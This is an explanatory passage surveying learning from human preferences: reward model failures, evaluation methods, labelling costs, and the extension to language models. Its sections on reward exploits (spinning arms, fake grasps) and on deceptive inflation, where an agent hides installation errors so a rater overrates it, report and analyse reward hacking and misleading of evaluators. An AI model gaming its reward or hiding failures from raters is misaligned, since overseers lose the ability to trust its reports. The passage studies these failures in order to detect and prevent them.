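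The Reacher agent folded its arm and spun very fast. In the recorded runs, states with a high reward had slightly higher joint speeds, so the reward model learned to give a little extra reward for speed. This hardly mattered there, because the speeds varied little. But the agent could spin much faster than anything in the data, and a small reward per unit of speed then outweighed everything else. The model still correctly rated an arm that was folded but not spinning below one that reached the target.

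In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The distance to the mouth and the signed difference in position therefore shrank together, and the model learned to reward a smaller signed difference. This difference is zero at the mouth and negative beyond it, so the agent got more reward for moving the spoon towards the back of the head than for feeding the person.

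Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, helped a great deal in Reacher. It did not help with feeding, because the reward model had learned to use a relevant input incorrectly. For itch scratching, neither more data nor a larger network was enough, but performance improved drastically when the researchers added an input indicating whether a scratch had succeeded.

A missing input can be just as harmful. In another version of the feeding task, Tien and colleagues hid the food from both the reward model and the agent. The success rate fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. An agent trained on the true reward with the same restricted view succeeded 99% of the time, so the failure came from the reward model, which could not learn to reward feeding without information about the food.

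These results come from frozen models, but collecting labels online may not fix the problem. In a preliminary test, Tien and colleagues ran 50 rounds. In each round, they recorded ten runs of the current agent, compared them with one another and with the old runs, and updated both networks. Test error was very low, but the model still appeared to reward the wrong thing. This is a reason not to rely too much on the Atari result. New labels can correct a spurious pattern only if they have enough weight relative to the old labels that support it, and if the network can represent the right pattern.

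### When the rater is fooled

The standard example of the second failure comes from OpenAI's 2017 post. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The rater saw a flat video, in which a hand around an object and a hand in front of it can look alike. The reward model had learned what the rater preferred, so it did not correct the rater's mistake.

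The team solved the problem without changing the learning algorithm, by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth more easily. Once a fake grasp looks different from a real one, the reward model can learn the difference from ordinary labels. But labels collected before such a fix still favour the fake, so it would be sensible to discard them.

The case is a single anecdote with a video and no figures. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) supplies a general theory. It assumes that the rater sees only part of what happens, forms a belief about the rest, and compares runs by their expected return under that belief. This expected return is the apparent return, *G*<sub>obs</sub>, as distinct from the true return, *G*. The standard algorithm does not model the hidden part and treats the rater's answers as comparisons of *G*. Lang and colleagues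 prove that with unlimited labels, and if each situation always looks the same to the rater, the algorithm learns *G*<sub>obs</sub> instead, up to a constant, so the agent maximises how good its behaviour looks to the rater.

Let *J*(π) and *J*<sub>obs</sub>(π) be the average true and apparent returns of a policy π. Let *E*⁺(π) be the average amount by which the rater overestimates its runs, counting underestimated runs as zero, and *E*⁻(π) the average amount by which the rater underestimates them. Then

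$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + E^+(\pi) - E^-(\pi).$$

Suppose the policy that looks best to the rater is not the best policy. Compared with the best policy, it has a higher *J*<sub>obs</sub> and a lower *J*, so its difference *E*⁺ − *E*⁻ must be larger. The rater must therefore overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, in which the agent sacrifices real performance to make its good work visible. Both terms describe how a policy affects the rater's estimates and don't imply an intention.

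In one example, an agent installs software while the rater sees only a log file. The agent can suppress error messages, so if the log doesn't mention the installation, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure. Suppose the installation works half the time. Success is worth 10, an openly reported failure −4, a hidden failure −6 and skipping the installation 0. When the log doesn't mention the installation, a trusting rater assumes a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure, and a suspicious rater assumes a 90% chance.

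| What the agent does | True value | Apparent value, trusting rater | Apparent value, suspicious rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs and reports errors | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Installs and hides errors | 2 | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.6 | −5.4 |

Training on the trusting rater's labels makes the agent hide errors, and adding more labels from the same rater reinforces this behavior. With these numbers, a rater prefers honest reporting only if their suspicion exceeds two thirds.

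A rater can also be too suspicious, as a second example shows. In it, a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent chooses a long, detailed log, which the rater would rather not see. If the rater assumes that no message means the agent did nothing, the agent will learn to produce the log every time. Lang and colleagues calculated where the agent's behaviour should switch in their versions of the two examples. Simulated agents switched exactly there in the first example and, in all but four settings, in the second.

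If the rater's beliefs are known, the algorithm can account for them when it fits the reward. In four small tests with simulated raters, this led to the best policy in three cases where the standard method had failed. In the fourth, the labels didn't contain enough information, because a successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Comparisons therefore determine only an average of the two rewards. The theory predicted the same kind of ambiguity in one of the three successes, and Lang and colleagues attributed that success to luck.

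This correction needs a precise description of what the rater believes about everything hidden from view, which nobody has for a realistic task. Small errors in the description lead to small errors in the learned return only when the labels leave no such ambiguity. Lang and colleagues also suggest combining many cheap judgements from a partial view with a few expensive ones from a full view. For the grasping robot, that could mean adding a second camera for some queries.

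### Testing the fit to the labels

Researchers can run some quick tests of a reward model before training another agent. The first is to check how well the model fits both its training labels and labels it has not seen. With synthetic labels, they can also compare the loss with its lower bound, which depends on the proportion of ties. A loss far above that bound suggests that the model has failed to learn from the labels.

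The test can mislead in both directions. In Enduro, the loss was more than four times the bound, but the agent played well. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the loss was fairly close to the bound, but these were two of the three games in which new agents exploited the frozen model. The labels for these two games were largely ties, which are easy to fit and give the model little information.

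The bound is also somewhat too strict, because the correction for random answers caps every prediction at 95%. If Ibarz and colleagues applied this correction to the loss they plotted, every label that is not a tie would add a loss of at least 0.05. With 10% ties, even a perfect model would have a loss about 1.7 times the bound. This would inflate the ratio of loss to bound most in games with few ties. With human raters, the true minimum is unknown because it depends on how often they contradict themselves.

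Testing a reward model on held-out labels can show that it has merely memorised its training data, but it can't detect causal confusion, because the new pairs come from the same kind of behaviour and contain the same misleading pattern. Tien and colleagues found models with 99.5% validation accuracy that produced worse agents than models with 98.5%. Held-out labels also can't show that a rater was fooled, because the rater's mistakes are in the test labels too.

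### Comparing the learned reward with the true one

On a benchmark, researchers can plot predicted rewards against true rewards, as Ibarz and colleagues did for stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. If the reward model is perfectly aligned, the points lie on a straight line.

The reward models for Enduro pass this test despite their high loss. Their predicted rewards agree well with the true rewards, particularly over 1,000 steps, whether the training labels were human or synthetic. If the points on a plot lie close to a line but the agent scores badly, the problem is probably in the reinforcement learning rather than the reward model.

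Both lengths are useful because a reward that arrives slightly too early or too late barely changes the sum over 1,000 steps but noticeably changes the sum over 25. Ibarz and colleagues link this short-range inaccuracy to the loopholes in the frozen models. A new agent can therefore exploit a model whose long-range plot looks good. The points also come from the trained agent's own play, where the model has been corrected most. In Montezuma's Revenge, the model trained on synthetic labels agreed with the score on the old agent's play, but a new agent exploited the frozen model.

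Plots like these also mark a model down for harmless differences, such as potential shaping. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, propose a distance that ignores them, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It compares two reward functions in two steps. The first replaces each reward function *R* with a standard version,

$$C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s', A, S') - R(s, A, S') - \gamma R(S, A, S')\big],$$

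where *S*, *A* and *S*′ are randomly drawn states and actions. Any potential shaping cancels out of this expression. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two standard versions over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is

$$D = \sqrt{(1 - \rho)/2},$$

which is 0 for perfect correlation, 0.71 for none and 1 for perfectly opposite rewards. Multiplying a reward function by a positive number doesn't change the correlation, so scale drops out as well.

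A small distance comes with a guarantee. If an agent behaves optimally for the learned reward, the true return it loses is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R \rVert}{1 - \gamma}\, D,$$

where ‖*R*‖ measures the typical size of the true reward and *K* depends on how well the chosen transitions cover what the optimal policies do. The guarantee is weak in practice. If every reward is 1 or −1 and γ = 0.99, no agent can lose more than 200. Even with the best possible coverage, *K* = 1, the bound only drops below 200 when *D* is less than 0.125, which requires a correlation of about 0.97.

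The states used to compute EPIC distances can change which reward model looks better. Tien and colleagues used EPIC to compare two reward models for the feeding task, one trained on error-free labels and one on noisy labels. On the runs used for reward learning, the noisy-label model was closer to the true reward, with a distance of 0.136 against 0.165 for the error-free model. On the states that agents visited when they trained on the models, the noisy-label model was farther from the true reward, at 0.164 against 0.130. An experimenter who used only the reward-learning runs would have picked the worse model.

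*STARC* (2023) points out that the first step of EPIC draws *S* and *S*′ independently, so it computes rewards for transitions that may be impossible. Gleave and colleagues consider this an advantage, because such transitions might become possible in a new environment. But a neural network that has never seen them may give arbitrary outputs. EPIC's main limitation is that it needs the true reward, or a substitute such as a model trained on a much larger set of human labels.

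### Training a fresh agent

A more demanding test repeats the frozen-model experiment by training a randomly initialised agent on the fixed reward model and observing what it does. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) argue in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that researchers should do this routinely. Most papers report only the performance of the agent that trained alongside the reward model. McKinney and colleagues write that if a fresh agent cannot learn the task from the finished model, the method has learned a policy from preferences rather than a reward function.

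They ran the test on the simulated robot HalfCheetah, with noisy synthetic labels. They kept the number of labels fixed and varied the original agent's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps, which changed how long it trained between rounds of labelling. In each setting, they learned ten reward models and trained five fresh agents on each. When the original agents trained longer, they did better, but the fresh agents did worse.

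Their proposed explanation is that a well-trained agent produces mostly good clips. In the 8-million-step runs, the labelled clips were concentrated at high true rewards, with few from the transition between bad and good behaviour. A fresh agent starts out behaving badly, so it spends its early training where the reward model has the least data. They did not see a significant effect of this kind in a much smaller environment, so it may not be general.

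In that small environment, the agent earns its reward by staying in one of two connected rooms, and the original agents rarely entered the other. With a single reward model, some fresh agents did much better than the original agent, but almost as many earned nearly nothing. When the researchers averaged five reward models, every fresh agent did at least as well as the original.

The models had assigned spuriously high rewards to some states in the neglected room. Averaging reduces such errors. If five errors are independent and equally large on average, their mean is typically less than half as large as a single error. The ensemble made little difference to the original agents, so it would have looked useless in a conventional evaluation. Ibarz and colleagues had dropped the ensemble and did not test whether it would have made their frozen models harder to exploit.

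A fresh agent may also fail for reasons unrelated to the reward model, such as poor exploration. Its predicted return helps to distinguish such failures from exploitation. If the fresh agent behaves worse than the original agent but earns a higher predicted return, it has exploited the model. If its predicted return is also lower, the learning algorithm may have failed. Agents can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which a better reward model would not fix. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites the game CoinRun, where the coin always lay to the right and agents could confuse fetching it with running right.

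A reward model can also pass the test and still be wrong. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, while the model ranks them A, C, B. Every agent trained on the model will choose A, so the mistake stays hidden until A becomes unavailable and the agent chooses C. The test also takes as much computing as the original training for each fresh agent.

### Judging the finished behaviour

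None of these tests can reveal that raters were fooled unless the true reward is available. A model that rewards fake grasps will still fit its labels and predict new labels from the same raters, and every new agent trained on it will learn to fake grasps. For a task without a known reward, people eventually have to check the agent's behavior using more information than the raters had during training. For a grasp, that could mean adding a second camera angle or waiting to see whether the hand can lift the object.

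The judges should also be outsiders who don't know which agent they are watching. The people who judged the 2017 backflips did know. A fairer test would mix complete episodes from different agents and ask the judges which episode in each pair they prefer. If they had no real preference between two agents, they would choose a given agent in at least 15 of 20 independent pairs only about 2% of the time.

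Evaluators need to see whole episodes because each moment of an exploit can look acceptable on its own. Any two seconds of the endless Pong rally look like competent play, and only a longer recording shows that nobody ever scores. But a blind comparison of a few episodes will usually miss rare failures. If an agent does something terrible in one episode out of a hundred, there is only an 18% chance of seeing it in 20 episodes. Like any test based on watching the agent, a blind comparison also covers only the conditions in which the agent was running.

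### Pessimism and other remedies

If exploits arise in states unlike the labelled data, where the reward model's predictions are unreliable, one remedy is to make the agent avoid those states. Tien and colleagues tried this by training a network to recognise such states and subtracting a penalty for them. The agent exploited this network as well and did even worse.

A related idea is pessimism under uncertainty, which means that when several learned estimates disagree, the agent should assume the true value is near the low end of their range. Suppose three models score one behaviour at 5, 5 and 5 and another at 1, 5 and 9. Both average 5, but a pessimistic agent prefers the first.

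*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. The algorithm trains several reward models and uses them to produce several estimates of *Q*, the expected return of each action. Where these estimates disagree most, it uses a smaller discount factor, so that uncertain future rewards count for less. If the next state appears to be worth 50, a discount factor of 0.99 adds 49.5 to the estimated value of the current action, while a factor of 0.9 adds only 45.

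OPRIDE did significantly better than earlier methods on simulated robot-arm and maze tasks, in some cases with only ten queries. It also chooses its queries in a new way, so the main results don't isolate the effect of pessimism, though Yang and colleagues report ablations in which each part was effective. Using a smaller discount factor is only pessimistic if future values are positive, as they are in the paper's formal setting, where rewards lie between 0 and 1. If rewards were centred on zero, as in the 2017 experiments, the same rule would make a bad future look less bad.

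Two other methods from 2026, both described earlier, address the same weakness. UBP2 directs labels to where an exploit is likely to appear. PAWS imitates recorded clips, which makes the policy less likely to produce behaviour that no one has recorded.

Pessimism only works if the reward models disagree where they are wrong. Networks trained on the same labels may all learn the same false pattern, as in the feeding task, where every recorded approach from the front supports that pattern. They will also agree about a fake grasp, because they all correctly predict that the rater will like it.

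## The cost of labelling and ways to reduce it

Many remedies for a faulty reward model, such as labelling until the end of training or asking several people the same question, take human time. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) estimated the cost of that time at less than a cent per Atari label.

### The bill for one agent

Christiano and colleagues report that contractors took 3 to 5 seconds to answer an average query. The table applies that speed and the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour to several runs.

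| Run | Labels | Time | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot benchmark, 2017 | 700 | 35 to 58 minutes | $4 to $7 |
| Backflip, 2017 | 900 | 45 to 75 minutes | $5 to $9 |
| Atari game, 2017 | 5,500 | 4.6 to 7.6 hours | $33 to $55 |
| Atari game, full schedule of 2018 | 6,800 | 5.7 to 9.4 hours | $41 to $68 |

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" estimates that 5,000 labels for an Atari run take about five hours and cost about $36. Computing for the same run cost about $25, for a day on a rented machine with 16 processors and one graphics card. Ibarz and colleagues assume a rate of 750 labels an hour, so their full labelling schedule takes about nine hours.

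These figures leave out a good deal of work. The contractors signed up for time slots in a spreadsheet, played the game for five minutes before rating it, and sometimes had to wait because the server had run out of clips. A "can't tell" answer takes time but produces no label. Someone also had to write the instructions. The wage is also an assumption, because Christiano and colleagues don't report what they paid.

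The labelling time is also for only one run, and research takes many. Ibarz and colleagues compared three ways of training on preferences, each with four labelling schedules, and ran every combination three times on each of nine games. People would have needed about 1,400 hours to supply all the labels, answering about a million queries at 750 an hour. This explains why most experiments in this field use synthetic labels. As a result, the evidence on how to reduce human labelling comes mostly from experiments in which no people gave labels.

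### How much of the behaviour people judge

A 2017 Atari run used 5,500 queries of 50 steps each, which covered 0.55% of its 50 million steps. This is consistent with the preprint's abstract, where Christiano and colleagues wrote that people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. In the conference version's abstract, they put the share at about 0.1%, which is too low for both the Atari runs and the backflip, where it was around 1%.

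The share was higher still for the Enduro agent that learned to keep level with traffic. Its 1,300 queries cover up to 65,000 steps, and it trained for 4 million frames. The share is at most 1.6% if a frame means one step of the agent, or 6.5% if it means one frame of the game, since the agent acts on every fourth game frame.

Christiano and colleagues say that learning a reward model reduces the amount of interaction a person has to supervise by roughly three orders of magnitude. On Atari, the reduction is a factor of about 180 when measured in steps watched and about 9,000 when measured in answers, because each answer covers 50 steps. The number of answers is closer to what a rater experiences, but hours worked is the best measure of labelling cost.

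### When fewer labels save money

Christiano and colleagues conclude that reducing labelling further already brings diminishing returns, because computing costs about as much as non-expert feedback. By their figures, an Atari agent costs $61 in labels and computing. Halving the number of labels would save $18, or 30%, and free labels would still leave $25 in computing costs. A method that needs a tenth as many labels but twice as much computing would save less than $8.

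The argument holds for simulated tasks that anyone can judge in a few seconds. If the rater were instead an engineer who costs $100 an hour, five hours of labelling would cost $500, about 95% of the total, and halving the labels would save nearly half the money. Slow judgements also make labelling more expensive. At a minute each, 5,000 comparisons would take 83 hours and cost about $600 even at the minimum wage.

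Training takes much longer on a physical robot than in simulation. The 50 million steps of an Atari run correspond to more than 900 hours of play, which a simulator can complete in about a day. A robot would have to run for that long in real time, with someone to reset and repair it, and a rater would have to be available for weeks. Reducing the number of labels would help little unless the robot could also learn from fewer steps.

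People's time can limit labelling even when the cost is low. Nine hours of comparing clips may cost only $66, but few people would want to spend that long teaching a robot one household task.

### Demonstrations, and labels made from them

A person can communicate more per minute by giving demonstrations than by labelling. Ibarz and colleagues report that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. They counted the time spent on both tasks, at rates of 750 labels an hour and 15 demonstration steps a second. At these rates, recording the demonstrations for one game took between 12 minutes (Breakout) and 84 minutes (Q\*bert), enough time to give about 145 to 1,050 labels.

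The saving comes partly from better early questions and partly from automatic labels that rank a recording of a tester's play above the agent's first clips. These labels raised scores in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. They lowered the score in Breakout, because the tester had never sent the ball behind the wall and the labels favoured his play over anything else.

With demonstrations, automatic labels and 3,400 ordinary labels, even the worst game scored higher than the median game did with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. (Scores are scaled so that random play is 0 and the best result on each game is 1.) The comparison between games is convincing about the direction of the effect, but nearly all of the labels were synthetic. "Human time" was calculated from the number of labels, not measured directly, and the calculation treats an hour of an expert game tester's time as equal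 to an hour of a contractor's.

### Ranking a few recordings

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) presents T-REX, a method that learns a reward model from poor demonstrations that someone has ranked from worst to best. Nobody has to answer questions during training. Twelve demonstrations make 66 pairs, so ranking them takes at most 66 comparisons.

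Sixty-six labels would be far too few to train a network that takes pixels as input, so T-REX cuts excerpts of 50 to 100 observations from the recordings and gives each pair of excerpts the label of the two games they came from. This turns 66 comparisons into 6,000 training pairs for most Atari games. Some of the labels are wrong, because a good game contains stretches where little happens. To reduce this problem, T-REX never starts the excerpt from the better game earlier than the one from the worse game, which also encourages the learned reward to rise as a game progresses. It then fits the reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula and uses that model to train a PPO agent without further labels.

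In the main Atari experiment, the recordings came from an agent at different stages of training on the true reward, and a program ranked them by their true scores. T-REX beat the best recording in seven of eight games. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then compared the same recordings. The researchers collected six answers per pair, used the most common one, and dropped pairs without a clear result.

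| Game | Best recording | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, workers' ranking | Workers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

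With the workers' rankings, T-REX still beat the best recording in five games. Each score is the best of three training runs, so it overstates how well the method usually does. The Q\*bert score also doubled with a quarter of the labels wrong, so much of the difference between columns is probably luck. Still, the result is good evidence that real people, even rather careless ones, can rank recordings well enough for some games. In a separate test on the Hopper with artificial errors, T-REX tolerated up to about 15% mislabelled pairs.

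Brown and colleagues contrast their 66 comparisons with the 3,400 labels used by Ibarz and colleagues. The scores they quote for the older method actually match its runs with 6,800 labels, so the difference in numbers is even larger. The difference in labour is much smaller, because Brown's workers watched recordings of complete games instead of clips of under two seconds. If a recording lasts two minutes and each pair plays side by side, 66 comparisons take 2.2 hours, while 3,400 clip labels take 4.5. Collecting six answers per pair would take 13 hours. One person could watch each recording once and then sort them in about half an hour, but would have to remember all twelve.

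On a task without a reward, no half-trained agent is available to supply the recordings, so Brown and colleagues tried recordings of novice human players, ranked by their true scores, on five games. T-REX beat the best novice in three of them, but scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge and did worse than the novices in Ms Pacman.

Another drawback of T-REX is that it collects all its labels before the agent starts training, so no new labels can correct the reward model as the agent's behaviour changes. Its reward model for Pong came to favour long games without a clear win or loss. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) reported similarly endless rallies in a Pong experiment where all the labels were also collected at the start.

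### Exploring before the first question

To make the earliest questions more useful, a PEBBLE agent spends its first 10,000 steps looking for variety. During this phase it receives the reward

$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert,$$

where $s^{(k)}$ is the *k*-th nearest neighbour of the state *s* among all the states visited so far. A state unlike any earlier one is far from its neighbours and earns a high reward, so the agent learns to produce many different movements. Only then does the rater see the first clips. The formula needs a sensible distance between states, which is easy to obtain when a state is a list of positions and velocities.

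Lee and colleagues used their method, PEBBLE, to teach a Hopper to do a backflip with 50 queries. The 2017 experiment used 900, but the two differ in too many ways to conclude that the labelling required fell 18-fold. PEBBLE reuses stored experience, chooses its queries differently and shows one-second clips instead of 1.5-second ones. In both cases the researchers answered the queries themselves and judged the flip from videos. Neither team reports the smallest number of queries that would have worked, so several hundred of the 900 may have been unnecessary.

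They taught other behaviours with similarly few queries, using 50 to make a pole on a cart swing round and 200 to make a four-legged robot wave a chosen leg. They used another 200 to correct a Walker that had earned the maximum benchmark score while walking on one leg. At 3 to 5 seconds each, 50 answers take about three or four minutes. These are among the few label-saving results in which people gave all the answers, although those people had designed the method.

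The benchmark tests described earlier give better support for exploration itself, though a program supplied the labels there. PEBBLE needed many more labels on its own benchmarks than for its backflip. On the walking and running tasks, it matched an agent trained on the true reward with 1,400 labels. On the robot arm tasks, it was given 2,500 to 10,000 labels for four tasks and up to 50,000 for the two hardest, sweeping an object into a hole and opening a drawer. No person answered 50,000 queries, which would take about 67 hours at 750 an hour.

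### Labels from the reward model and from other tasks

Another way to save labels is to use the reward model's confident predictions as labels. If it predicts with 99% confidence that a rater would prefer clip 1, the algorithm can record that preference as a pseudo-label and train on it. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) added this to PEBBLE, along with random cropping, which cuts shorter pieces out of labelled clips and keeps the original label. Both steps add training pairs without asking raters more questions, and in the main benchmark tests both improved results for a given number of synthetic labels.

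Pseudo-labels cannot correct a mistake that the reward model makes confidently. If the model wrongly scores spinning above reaching, it will label new pairs the same way, and training on those labels makes the error harder to remove. The gain has to come from training the model to give consistent rewards across many pairs that nobody has labelled. This may work better for some inputs than for others. Ibarz and colleagues had little success with a related technique on Atari and suggested that a game's reward may change too abruptly between similar images.

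Labels from earlier tasks can also help. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) train a reward model on preference data from a family of related tasks so that it can be fitted to a new task in a few training steps. A model trained on opening a door and closing a drawer, for example, doesn't have to learn again that the positions of the hand and the object matter. They report a twentyfold reduction in the labels needed for a new task in simulations of a robot arm, and they also tested the method on a real arm. This figure excludes the labels for the earlier tasks, so the method is worthwhile only if many similar tasks follow.

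### Starting from recorded behaviour

If a large set of recordings already exists, an agent can learn most of what it needs about the environment before anyone answers a question. The labels then only have to indicate which of the recorded behaviours is wanted. Yang and colleagues make this division explicit in their analysis of OPRIDE. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall from the best policy is at most about

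$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{d}{K(1-\gamma)}},$$

where *N* is the size of the recorded dataset, *K* is the number of queries, *C* measures how poorly the recordings cover good behaviour, and *d* measures how complicated the reward can be. Four times as many labels halve the second term but leave the first unchanged.

OPRIDE used ten queries per task. Earlier research had found that agents trained on recorded behaviour can do well even with a wrong reward, because they stay close to what they have seen. To test how much the ten answers contributed, Yang and colleagues trained the same algorithm with a reward of zero everywhere and with random rewards.

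| Task | Zero reward | Random reward | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee push | 7.6 | 5.8 | 59.4 |
| Disassemble | 9.3 | 16.8 | 26.6 |
| Hammer | 38.1 | 46.1 | 50.3 |
| Push | 57.5 | 34.4 | 59.1 |
| Push wall | 81.9 | 80.1 | 102.2 |
| Soccer | 33.3 | 41.1 | 45.4 |
| Sweep | 29.0 | 29.0 | 78.5 |

On these seven tasks, agents trained with a reward of zero scored 36.7 on average, and OPRIDE scored 60.2. The labels made a large difference in Coffee push and Sweep, but hardly any in Push. In Soccer, an agent trained on the true reward with its sign reversed scored 44.0, almost as much as OPRIDE. Papers on learning from recordings should include comparisons with zero or reversed rewards, because a good score with ten labels may have little to do with the labels. The main text of the OPRIDE paper doesn't state whether people or a program answered the queries.

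The method also reduces human labour by using more computation. After every answer, it updates several reward models and the value estimates based on them before choosing the next question. This is manageable with ten queries, but the human rater has to wait between questions.

Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, prepare more of the work in advance. Before seeing any preference, their system learns from the recordings to describe each state *s* by a vector *B*(*s*), usually of a few hundred numbers. It also learns a family of policies, one for each task vector *z*, such that the policy for *z* does well when the reward is high in states whose *B*(*s*) points the same way as *z*. Learning a new task then means finding the right *z*. The score of a clip is

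$$z \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k} B(s_t),$$

and the usual logistic formula turns the difference between two scores into a predicted preference. As long as *B* stays fixed, the loss is convex in *z*, meaning that it has no inferior local minimum in which the search could get stuck. There are only a few hundred numbers to fit, compared with at least 64,000 weights in the Atari reward model of 2017, so it is plausible that fewer labels suffice.

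Finding *z* alone gave moderate results. Using the labels to adjust *B* and the policies as well raised the average score on four Walker tasks from 533 to 763. With this adjustment, cutting the labels from 2,000 pairs to 200 lowered performance by only about 10% on four Quadruped tasks. At 750 pairs an hour, this cut reduces the labelling time from 2.7 hours to 16 minutes.

A program answered those queries. The team also tested their method on existing human labels for three robot-arm tasks. It did clearly better than an earlier method without a reward model on one task, slightly worse on another, and about as well as the strongest competitor on the third. Results varied by around ten points between runs, so the smaller differences mean little. These tests show that the method can learn from human answers, but not that 200 of them would be enough.

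Recordings limit what an agent can learn, however many labels it gets. In one task, a point had to move to the bottom right corner of a square, which it rarely reached in the recordings. The agent scored 6 on this task, compared with 927 when the target was the top left corner. Somebody also has to collect the recordings. This takes only computing for a simulated robot, but for a real one it may cost more than it saves on labels.

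UBP2, the 2026 method that requests labels for uncertain behaviour with a high predicted reward, combines these requests with planning. A planning agent learns a model of how the environment responds and uses it to compare possible actions before trying them. Planning mainly reduces how much the agent needs to interact with the environment, which would matter most on a physical robot, but the published tests used simulated robot arms and synthetic labels.

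### AI models as raters

A vision-language model, an AI system trained on images and text, can also answer the queries. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested this. A person writes a sentence describing the goal, such as folding a cloth diagonally. The program shows the vision-language model two images of the agent's surroundings, asks which is closer to the goal, and trains a reward model on the answers. The rest of the procedure follows PEBBLE. The program asks for comparisons because vision-language models give noisy and inconsistent scores when asked to rate one image. Christiano and colleagues gave the same reason for asking people to compare.

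The method worked on simulated tasks that included balancing a pole, moving objects with a robot arm, and handling cloth and rope. But it shows the model single images instead of clips. One image is enough to judge a goal that is visible in a photograph, like a folded cloth. It is not enough to judge a backflip, because a Hopper halfway round looks the same whether it is completing the turn or falling on its head.

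Later work has applied the idea elsewhere. One 2025 method, mentioned earlier, trains a policy directly on a vision-language model's answers. A 2026 traffic-control system uses preferences from a language model that receives no images.

Wang and colleagues checked the model's labels against answers computed from the benchmark's own measure of progress. The model was right more often when the two images differed a lot. This measures accuracy against a known reward, which is not quite the same as agreement with people. In the T-REX experiment, Mechanical Turk workers agreed with the true scores on only 59% to 88% of pairs, so an AI rater could be more accurate than paid workers on some tasks. Testing this would require giving both the same pairs.

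The effect of labelling errors depends on their kind as well as their number. Different people make partly different mistakes, and some of these cancel out. A single AI model may misjudge the same scene in the same way every time, in which case adding more of its cheap labels only reinforces the mistake in the reward model. An AI rater shown flat video of a robot hand between the camera and an object could wrongly judge that the hand was grasping the object, as human raters did.

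A person still has to describe the goal, choose camera angles that show whether the agent has reached it, and judge the finished behaviour. Someone should also check a sample of the model's labels. If people and the model agree about 85% of the time, about 200 randomly chosen pairs are enough to estimate the rate of agreement to within five percentage points. A person who labels 750 pairs an hour could do this in 16 minutes, but would have to repeat the check as the agent starts to do things that weren't in the first sample.

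## The same pipeline in language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the observation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself, which outputs a probability for every possible token. As with backflips, it is easier to recognise a good summary than to define one.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the 2017 method to GPT-2, a model with 774 million parameters (adjustable weights) already trained to predict web text. Christiano was a co-author. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) revised the procedure for summaries, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used it to build InstructGPT, a version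 of GPT-3 that follows instructions. All three teams worked at OpenAI.

| | Robots and Atari, 2017 | Language models, 2019–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Rater compares | Two clips of one to two seconds | Two to nine answers to one prompt |
| Reward model scores | Every step | The whole answer, once |
| Reward model starts from | Random weights | A pretrained language model |
| Policy starts from | Random weights | A pretrained language model, usually after imitating demonstrations |
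| Labels arrive | Throughout training | Mostly in batches |
| Restraint on the policy | Entropy bonus | Penalty for drifting from the starting model |

### One score for a whole answer

Stiennon and colleagues score a summary only when it is finished. The reward model gives no reward for earlier tokens, and the discount factor is 1, so the return is that single score. Ouyang and colleagues call this a bandit environment, in which the model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the episode ends. The Bradley–Terry formula then applies to the difference between two scores instead of the difference between two sums of rewards.

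This removes the problem of the undetermined constant, because adding a constant to every answer's score raises the return of long and short answers by the same amount. The reward model also no longer has to divide a label among steps, but the reinforcement learning algorithm now has to determine which words contributed to the score.

Reading takes longer than watching a clip, so the teams tried to collect more preference data from each prompt. Ziegler and colleagues showed raters four answers and had them pick the best. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank four to nine answers, which gives 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt.

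Ziegler and colleagues also tried scores from 1 to 10. Two good raters would often use the scale differently, and scores drifted during training as raters adjusted to the changing policy's output. Comparisons should, in theory, avoid this problem.

### A reward model that can already read

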